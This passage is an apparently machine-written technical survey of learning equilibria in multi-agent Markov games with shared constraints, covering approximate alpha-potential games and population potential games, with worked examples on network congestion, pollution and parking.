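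Feng, Dorothy and Fu claim in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* that strong duality holds if each agent can always bring the cost strictly below the limit, whatever the others do. The first example above contradicts this, because either agent can make the cost zero by picking option 1 and there is still a duality gap. Their proof assumes that the set of achievable outcomes is convex, which is true only if the agents can correlate their actions. Their method doesn't need a feasible starting policy. It uses a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁵ and returns a random choice from the policies it visited. In the example, this can be the policy that breaks the limit about half the time, however long the method runs.

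Changing prices can work if the agents' policies may change over time. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025) let the agents keep playing while the price changes, and count the whole sequence of policies as the solution. They prove that this sequence is an equilibrium and that it meets the limit on long-run average cost with probability 1. In the example, suppose the price starts at zero and changes by 0.1 times the excess cost, and the agents always find the better equilibrium. The agents break the limit for about 20 rounds while the price climbs to 1. After that they alternate between the two options and earn 3.5 on average, because the price now coordinates them as the shared coin did. The method does not guarantee that the cost stays within the limit in each round.

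The result also depends on how the agents find an equilibrium. If they start each round from their previous policies, neither agent gains by being the only one to leave option 2 until the price passes 2. Both then move to option 1 and stay there, earning 3.

### Taking turns without breaking the limit

Alatur and colleagues avoid using Lagrange multipliers for the whole group by adapting the turn-taking method for games without limits. The agents start from a feasible joint policy, and each in turn looks for its best policy among those that keep the joint policy feasible. Each search is a single-agent problem, so a Lagrange multiplier works. Only the agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy, and the process stops when no gain is above ε/2. With n agents, H periods per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the method reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium within 2nH/ε rounds.

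Every joint policy the agents reach as they update must be feasible, or they can get stuck. Suppose two agents meet a limit only if both pick option 1. If both pick option 2, neither has a feasible policy to switch to, because switching alone still breaks the limit.

Finding a starting point that satisfies the limit can be hard. With a single limit, a planner can minimise the expected value of the limited quantity by solving an ordinary decision process, but its table grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent affects only its own state and its own part of the limited quantity, each can minimise its part separately.

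The order of moves can also determine each agent's share. In the one-unit example, if both agents start with 0.2, the first to move raises its share to 0.8 and the other stays at 0.2.

If the agents have a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action, they need a number of samples proportional to 1/ε³. If they can learn only by playing, and must respect the limit while they do, the number is proportional to

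$$\frac{n\,S^2H^{10}\sum_iA_i}{\epsilon^5c^2},$$

where S is the number of states and $A_i$ the number of actions of agent i. The constant c is a margin by which each agent can always stay below the limit, as long as the others' policies allow it. For eight agents with four actions each, two states, 20 periods, ε = 1 and c = 1, this is about 10¹⁶ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for turn-taking without a limit was about 82 million episodes.

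In a test, two agents crossed a 4 × 4 grid in six moves, from the same corner to a cell worth 10. Meeting on any cell other than the start or the target counted as a collision, and the expected number of collisions was limited to 0.1. The agents' policies led to one collision with probability 0.1, which is exactly the limit. When the limit was replaced with a penalty for each collision, one of the policies that solved the problem made a collision certain.

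Alatur and colleagues also tested a two-period version of the game with eight agents and four facilities. As they describe it, this version's limit cannot be broken, because the cost arises only in the half of episodes that start in the distancing state, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.5.

### Learning separately under a limit

In *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) let all the agents change their policies at the same time instead of taking turns. Each agent observes the state, its own actions and rewards, and the shared cost, but not the other agents' actions or policies.

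Their method replaces the original problem with a series of easier ones, each close to the current joint policy $\pi^{(t)}$. In round t, the agents try to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Phi(\pi)-\frac{\lVert\pi-\pi^{(t)}\rVert^2}{2\eta}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}+\frac{\lVert\pi-\pi^{(t)}\rVert^2}{2\eta}+\beta\le\alpha.$$

The squared distance appears twice, once to discourage large changes and once to tighten the limit for policies further away. If η is small enough, the problem has a single solution that gradient steps can find. β is a small safety margin.

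The agents solve each of these problems approximately, without communicating:

1. They play a batch of episodes, and each agent estimates the expected cost from the costs it observes.
2. If the estimate is within the limit, up to a tolerance that shrinks over time, each agent takes a step that raises its own value. If not, each takes a step that lowers the shared cost. Either step also pulls the agent's policy back towards its policy at the start of the round.
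3. After many such steps, the agents pick one of the later policies that passed the cost test and start the next round from there.

The second step needs no central controller, because the agents' separate steps add up to one joint step, as in the basic gradient method. The third step needs some coordination, because the agents must use a shared random number to all pick the same policy in the sequence. Jordan and colleagues also point out that running the same algorithm is an implicit form of coordination.

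With exact gradients, one of the policies reached within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴ is an ε-Nash equilibrium. When the agents learn from play, the number of samples is proportional to 1/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128, compared with 32 for the best comparable methods without a limit. Both results require that the agents start with a policy strictly below the limit and that, in every round, they have a way to stay below the tightened limit by a fixed margin.

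The agents may exceed the limit while they are learning, because they discover that a policy breaks it only by playing that policy, and change it only afterward. This is acceptable for an energy budget that can occasionally be exceeded, but not for a limit on collisions.

Jordan and colleagues tested the method on a pollution game with two, four and eight factories. Clean production earns 2 and dirty production earns 4. If any factory produces dirtily, every factory pays a tax of 4 in the next period. A limit on clean production represents a minimum requirement on total output. The factories' policies converged and approximately met the limit.

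However, this game does not have an exact potential if the factories can react to pollution. Suppose there are two factories, γ is 0.9 and the air starts clean. Both factories start with a policy of always producing cleanly. Factory 1 changes its policy to produce dirtily when the air is clean, factory 2 changes its policy to produce dirtily when the air is polluted, and then they switch back in the same order. The gains to the factory making each switch are −8.4, 0.9, 34 and 0, which add up to 26.5, but an exact potential would require them to add up to zero. The second test, an energy market, raises the same doubt, because the energy that producers sell affects the next period's demand. These experiments suggest that the method can work outside the class of games that the proof covers.

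### Staying inside the limit at every step

In 2025, Jordan and Kamgarpour found a method that lets all agents update at the same time without ever breaking the limit, but only for games whose state doesn't change. Each agent adds a barrier to its payoff, equal to η times the logarithm of the margin left before the limit. The barrier falls to minus infinity as the margin shrinks to zero. Because it is the same for all agents, the game keeps a potential. The agents also shorten their steps near the limit, so that one joint step never uses more than half of the margin.

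In the one-unit example with payoffs equal to the amounts taken, each agent's slope is

$$1-\frac{\eta}{1-x_1-x_2}.$$

Both agents therefore increase their amounts at the same speed until the margin is η. If they start at 0.1 and 0.3 with η = 0.01, they stop at 0.395 and 0.595, so the agent that started with more also ends with more. With square-root payoffs, the fraction acts as the same per-unit penalty on both agents, and they move towards the equal split.

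The number of steps is proportional to 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε⁴ for the earlier method with exact slopes. Each agent must know the slope of its own payoff, how much margin remains before the limit, and how its own action changes that margin. In a simulation, five users sent data over a network with capacity limits on two links, and the flows stayed within both limits throughout. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave noisy estimates and Markov games to future work, so agents must still take turns if a limit has to hold while they learn in a changing environment.

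None of these methods is designed to divide the limit fairly. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) has agents learn how much responsibility each one takes for a shared constraint.

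## What can be said when no exact potential function exists?

The game with the overheating link, the eight-agent facility game and the pollution game all lack an exact potential, but in experiments on the last two the agents' policies still converged. This might be because some function approximately tracks each agent's gains, and maximising that function might still lead to policies close to an equilibrium.

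### Rosenthal's potential over time

In a Markov congestion game, every state is a congestion game, and the transition probabilities depend on how many agents use each resource. Each state therefore has a Rosenthal potential, and the natural candidate for a potential of the whole game is the discounted sum of these state potentials. This sum would be an exact potential if the agents could not affect the next state.

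The three users of the overheating link show how it goes wrong when they can. At γ = 0.5, the only equilibrium split has two users on A and one on B.

| Split while A is up | Discounted delay on A | Discounted delay on B | Discounted total of Rosenthal's potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on A, 2 on B | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 on A, 1 on B | 7.2 | 7.2 | 15.6 |

Starting from the first split, a user who moves from B to A lowers its own discounted delay by 0.8 but raises the candidate potential by 1.6. The move causes outages, in which everyone waits six minutes. Each outage period counts as six minutes in the user's own delay but as 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 in Rosenthal's potential. A planner who minimised the candidate potential would keep the second user off A, even though that user would prefer to switch to it.

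The boats that share one fish stock raised the same problem, as does any resource that wears out with use.

### A potential with a margin of error

*Markov α-Potential Games* keeps the idea of a potential but lets it be wrong by up to α. A function Φ is accurate to within α if, for every agent i, every starting state s, and every two joint policies π and σ that differ only in agent i's policy,

$$\Big|\big(V_i^{\sigma}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)\big)-\big(\Phi^{\sigma}(s)-\Phi^{\pi}(s)\big)\Big|\le\alpha.$$

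The α of a game is the smallest error possible for any function in a broad class of bounded, continuous functions. The paper proves that some function in the class has this error, and calls that function an α-potential. If α is 0, the game is a Markov potential game.

Maximising Φ still finds an approximate equilibrium. Suppose the joint policy π\* maximises Φ from every starting state. If agent i alone switches to another policy, Φ cannot rise, so agent i's value can rise by at most α. This holds for every agent, so π\* is an α-Nash equilibrium. If Φ at π\* is only within ε of its maximum, no agent can gain more than α + ε.

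The proof needs a single joint policy that maximises Φ from every starting state. Such a policy exists if Φ is the discounted total of a stage potential, because maximising Φ is then a Markov decision process for a single planner who chooses every agent's action. For other functions Φ, there may be no such policy. The agents can still maximise the average of Φ over the starting states, but α then limits only an agent's average gain from changing its policy, and the gain from a rare starting state may be larger.

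In the example, when one user changes strategy, the change in the discounted total of Rosenthal's potential is within 2.4 minutes of the change in that user's delay, even if the users randomise. So at the split that minimises this total, no user can save more than 2.4 minutes by deviating. The most any user can actually save is 0.8 minutes.

A loop of policy changes gives a lower bound on α. The changes in Φ around the loop add up to zero, and each agent's gain from its move differs from the change in Φ by at most α, so if the gains from m moves add up to L, α is at least |L|/m. With γ = 0.9, the users of the overheating link had a loop of four moves whose changes in delay added up to −6.75, so α is at least 6.75/4 ≈ 1.69.

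Every finite Markov game has an approximate potential function for some α, because a constant function is off by at most the largest gain an agent can make. This alone guarantees nothing, since every joint policy is an equilibrium to within that largest gain. In the exclusive-or game, where one agent wants the picks to match and the other wants them to differ, each of the four moves in the loop gained 18, so α is at least 18. No agent in that game can gain more than 18, so a constant function is as good an approximate potential as any.

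Very small loops connect α to the derivative tests for exact potentials. Let agent i shift its policy by a small amount h and agent j by a small amount k, and then let both shift back in the same order. The four gains add up to approximately

$$hk\left(\frac{\partial^2V_j}{\partial\pi_i\,\partial\pi_j}-\frac{\partial^2V_i}{\partial\pi_i\,\partial\pi_j}\right),$$

which must be zero if the game has an exact potential. In 2025 Guo and Zhang, together with Xinyu Li, built a theory of dynamic games on this symmetry. According to *Markov Population Potential Game*, they proved that a potential exists if second derivatives of this kind match for the agents' value functions. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* adds that they use the size of the mismatch to measure how far a game is from having a potential, and that they apply the theory to systems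 that change continuously and at random. The condition is hard to check in practice, because each value function depends on the rewards and transitions of all later periods.

### How large is α?

For Markov congestion games, *Markov α-Potential Games* derives a bound by testing the discounted total of Rosenthal's potential, Ψ. Within one period, Rosenthal's potential changes by exactly as much as the deviating agent's payoff, so errors can enter only through the next state. Suppose each of N agents adds 1/N to the load on every resource it uses, and changing the loads by a total of x changes the probability of any next state by at most ζx. One agent can then shift the probabilities of the next state by a total of at most 2ζSE/N, where S is the number of states and E the number of resources. Such a shift matters only to the extent that Ψ differs from the agent's own value. If payoffs are never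 negative, this difference is at most the largest value of Ψ. Adding up the errors over time gives

$$\alpha\le\frac{2\,\zeta\,\gamma\,S\,E\,\Psi_{\max}}{N(1-\gamma)}.$$

For the three users with γ = 0.5, ζ is 1.5 and the largest value of Ψ is 24, so the bound is 96 minutes, even though no user's discounted delay can exceed 12 minutes.

Relative to what an agent can earn, the bound is no smaller for a thousand agents than for ten. The bound has N in its denominator, but the model also makes each agent's payoff proportional to 1/N. One agent among a thousand hardly affects the next state, but that small effect reaches the 999 others, and Ψ takes them into account.

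The paper's other class consists of teams whose members also have private preferences. Each agent receives a shared reward plus a private reward of absolute value at most κ. Using the value of the shared reward as the approximate potential, the paper proves that α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)². A shorter argument improves this bound to 2κ/(1 − γ). An agent's value differs from the value of the shared reward by the discounted total of its private rewards, which lies between −κ/(1 − γ) and κ/(1 − γ), so no deviation can change that difference by more than 2κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the two bounds are 2,000 and 20.

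Since these bounds are loose, the paper also searches for a good potential numerically. It considers only functions that are the discounted total of some stage potential φ. Let $d^{\pi}(x,a)$ be the discounted number of periods in which the game is in state x and the agents take the joint action a, if they follow π from a given starting state. The search then minimises an error y subject to

$$\Big|\sum_{x,a}\big(d^{\pi}(x,a)-d^{\sigma}(x,a)\big)\big(\phi(x,a)-r_i(x,a)\big)\Big|\le y$$

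for every starting state, every agent i and every two joint policies π and σ that differ only in agent i's policy. Each constraint is linear in the unknowns φ and y, but there are infinitely many policies, so this is a linear program with infinitely many constraints. The paper's algorithm draws policies at random. If they satisfy the current limit y, it lowers y slightly. If they violate it, it raises y and adjusts φ.

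The paper applied this algorithm to a facility game with eight agents and γ = 0.99. An agent at facility A, B, C or D receives 1, 2, 4 or 6 times the number of agents there. A facility becomes congested when more than four agents pick it and recovers only when at most two do. Congestion lowers rewards by 100. With 16 states and 65,536 joint actions, φ would have more than a million entries, so the experimenters fixed φ at Rosenthal's potential and adjusted only y. The estimate fell to 0, and the paper suggests that the game may be an exact Markov potential game, at least for some parameters.

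It isn't one for the parameters of the experiment. Suppose three agents always pick C, three always pick D, and agents i and j each pick C or D while no facility is congested. If i and j pick the same facility, it has five agents and becomes congested, and it stays congested because three agents keep returning. From then on, i goes to A alone and earns 1 per period. Agent j joins the three agents at whichever of C and D still works, and earns 16 or 24. Now let i switch from C to D, then j, and then let both switch back in the same order. Any penalties cancel in the sum of the gains, as do the rewards from before the congestion, which leaves

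$$99\times(24+16-1-1)=3{,}762.$$

So α is at least 3,762/4, or about 940. For comparison, an agent who always has one of four places at D has a value of 2,400. Random draws rarely produce such a combination of policies, which may be why the algorithm did not find it.

The example also shows a weakness of α. It covers every joint policy, including ones no sensible group would adopt, such as three agents returning forever to a facility they keep congested. Learners may never come near the policies that make α large.

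### Learning with an approximate potential

*Markov α-Potential Games* extends the analysis of the projected Q-value method to games with an approximate potential Φ. All N agents update their policies at once, so the proof splits each joint update into changes by single agents. For each of these changes, the change in Φ can differ from the change in that agent's own value by up to α. An update therefore raises Φ by at least a multiple of the squared distance that the policies move, minus N²α. When the policies move only a little, N²α is the larger term, and the proof no longer guarantees that Φ increases.

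The bound on the average Nash gap therefore stops shrinking. However long the agents learn, it stays proportional to

$$\frac{\min(D,S)^2\,\sqrt{NA}\;N\sqrt{\alpha}}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where D is the distribution mismatch coefficient and A the largest number of actions per agent. Take eight agents with four actions each, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and D = 1. Ignoring constants, α has to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to bring this down to 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible value. A joint policy that maximises Φ has a much better guarantee, since its gap is at most α.

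The paper also proposes a method in which only one agent changes its policy, and only in one state, at each step. Each agent calculates its best one-step response in every state and how much it would gain, including a small bonus for randomness. The agent with the largest gain across all states then adopts its response in the state where that gain occurs. This takes less computation than the turn-taking method of Song and colleagues, where each agent must solve a whole decision process, but someone still has to compare the agents' gains. The factor in the bound that depends on the number of agents grows only as $N^{3/4}$. The dependence on α is worse, because for small α the bound levels off in proportion to $\alpha^{1/4}$ instead of $\alpha^{1/2}$.

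In experiments, both methods worked with Q-values estimated from samples. In the facility game, when D was congested, two agents learned to pick it, the most that still lets it recover, and four learned to pick C. The one-at-a-time method settled faster in this game, but the simultaneous method settled faster in a voting game, where 16 agents approve or reject a project and all receive 1 if at least half approve. Agents in the voting game also have private rewards, which for one agent are worth up to 1 per period, as much as the shared reward. They learned to approve almost unanimously when enthusiasm for the project was high, and at least half approved when it was low. The paper reports that the measured regret was far below its bounds.

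Guarantees are weaker still when agents see only their own costs. If they keep their policies fixed while collecting data, the bound in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* contains a term proportional to $\alpha^{1/6}$. For the same eight agents, again ignoring constants, α must be about 10⁻¹⁰ for this term to fall to 1. With γ = 0.9, the term for one agent's influence on the next state reaches 1 if a single action can shift the transition probabilities by about one percentage point.

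Another result in the same paper gives a far more useful bound when the approximate potential is the discounted total of a stage potential. This bound includes the error α only as an added term, so an error of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the bound on the average gap. The discounted total of Rosenthal's potential has this form, so Markov congestion games are the obvious application.

The paper applies it to games in which each resource has its own state, and the states change independently of one another given how many agents use each resource. An earlier method for these games, by Qiwen Cui and co-authors, needs a central computer to find an equilibrium of a large game at every update. The new method needs only each agent's own cost. Its average gap still falls at a rate of $T^{-2/15}$ over T periods, but only to a floor that depends on how strongly the dynamics couple the agents and vanishes as the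 coupling does. In one example, people with jobs to run share a set of machines. Each person picks a machine and observes only the delay of their own job. A machine's state may represent its queue or its working condition. Because of the floor, the guarantee is weaker for a resource that the agents can exhaust.

### Crowds in place of agents

Traffic models don't represent individual agents. In *Markov Population Potential Game*, the unknowns are the flows $x_t(s,a)$, the share of all travellers who are in state s at stage t and take action a. A representative traveller treats the flows as given and solves an ordinary decision process. The flows are an equilibrium if they result from everyone following a policy that is optimal for this traveller.

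In 1956, Martin Beckmann and co-authors found a potential for such crowds in a single period. It works like Rosenthal's, with an integral in place of the sum. In Pigou's example, road 2 takes x minutes when a share x of the drivers use it, and the potential is (1 − x) + x²/2. Its slope is x − 1, the delay on road 2 minus the delay on road 1. The minimum is at x = 1, where everyone uses road 2.

With several stages, the paper requires a function Φ of the flows whose slopes are the discounted Q-values of the representative traveller:

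$$\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x_t(s,a)}=\gamma^t\,Q_t(s,a).$$

In words, adding a few travellers who take action a in state s must raise Φ, per traveller added, by what each can expect to earn from then on. This condition replaces the comparison of one agent's policies before and after a deviation.

Two conditions guarantee that Φ exists. The first is that more travellers on one option must change the reward of a second option by as much as the same increase on the second would change the reward of the first. Two streams of cars that merge on equal terms might satisfy this. The condition fails where a side road gives way to a main road, because main-road traffic delays cars on the side road but side-road traffic does not delay cars on the main road. If the condition holds, each stage has its own potential.

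The second condition concerns transitions. Let $\mu_{t+1}(s')$ be the share of travellers in state s′ at the next stage. If slightly more travellers take action a in state s, this share changes at the rate

$$P(s'\mid s,a)+\sum_{s'',a''}x_t(s'',a'')\,\frac{\partial P(s'\mid s'',a'')}{\partial x_t(s,a)}.$$

The first term describes where the extra travellers go. The second describes how their presence changes where everyone else goes, and the condition requires it to be zero. The extra travellers then change later stages only by being there, and the discounted sum of the stage potentials has the right slopes. The usual models of route choice meet this condition, since a driver who picks a road always ends up at the end of it, however many others pick it too.

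In parking, by contrast, maximising the sum of the stage potentials can give the best outcome for the group instead of an equilibrium. Suppose 1,000 drivers each choose between a garage, which is worth 0.25 to them, and searching the streets for a free space, which is worth 1. If x drivers search, each finds a space with probability 100/(100 + x), and a driver who finds none gets nothing. In equilibrium, 300 drivers search, because their chance is then 0.25 and the two options are equally good. The rewards don't depend on the flows here, so the sum of the stage potentials is the drivers' total reward. It is highest when only 100 drivers search, because each extra searcher lowers the others' chances. Each of the 100 then has a chance of 0.5, so a driver in the garage would gain about 0.25 by searching instead.

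Each driver is a negligible part of this crowd, yet the error does not vanish, because the tiny harm that one driver does to each of the others adds up to as much as the driver's own stake. The bound for congestion games does not improve with more agents for the same reason. The paper lists models of parking search and of ride-hailing drivers looking for passengers as examples that meet the condition on rewards but may not meet the one on transitions.

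When no exact potential function exists, the paper proves that the optimisation still gives an approximate equilibrium and bounds its error ε. This error is the largest difference in Q-value between two actions that travellers in the same state both use. In the parking example, ε is 0.25. One bound needs only the rewards and transitions, so a modeller can calculate it before running the optimisation. For a test game with six states, six actions and ten stages, this bound is about 2.5, although rewards in a single stage differ by at most 2. A second bound uses the solution and was much tighter in the experiments.

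The paper's algorithm first calculates the flows that the current policy produces. It then works backwards through the stages to find the gradient of the objective, including the effect of travellers on one another's transitions, and takes a projected gradient step. The tests used an artificial game, not a road network, with up to 200 states, 200 actions and 100 stages. In every setting, the algorithm brought the average relative difference in Q-value below 0.001 in two iterations. The standard method for traffic models, which mixes the current policy with a shrinking share of the best response to it, took 23 to 47 iterations with 50 or more stages and over 100 with 20 stages.

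A third method, which switched everyone to the best response at every iteration, never converged. Yet by the paper's measure its error was always zero, because everyone in a given state took the same action, leaving no other action in use to compare it with. A small ε therefore doesn't rule out a better action that nobody is using.
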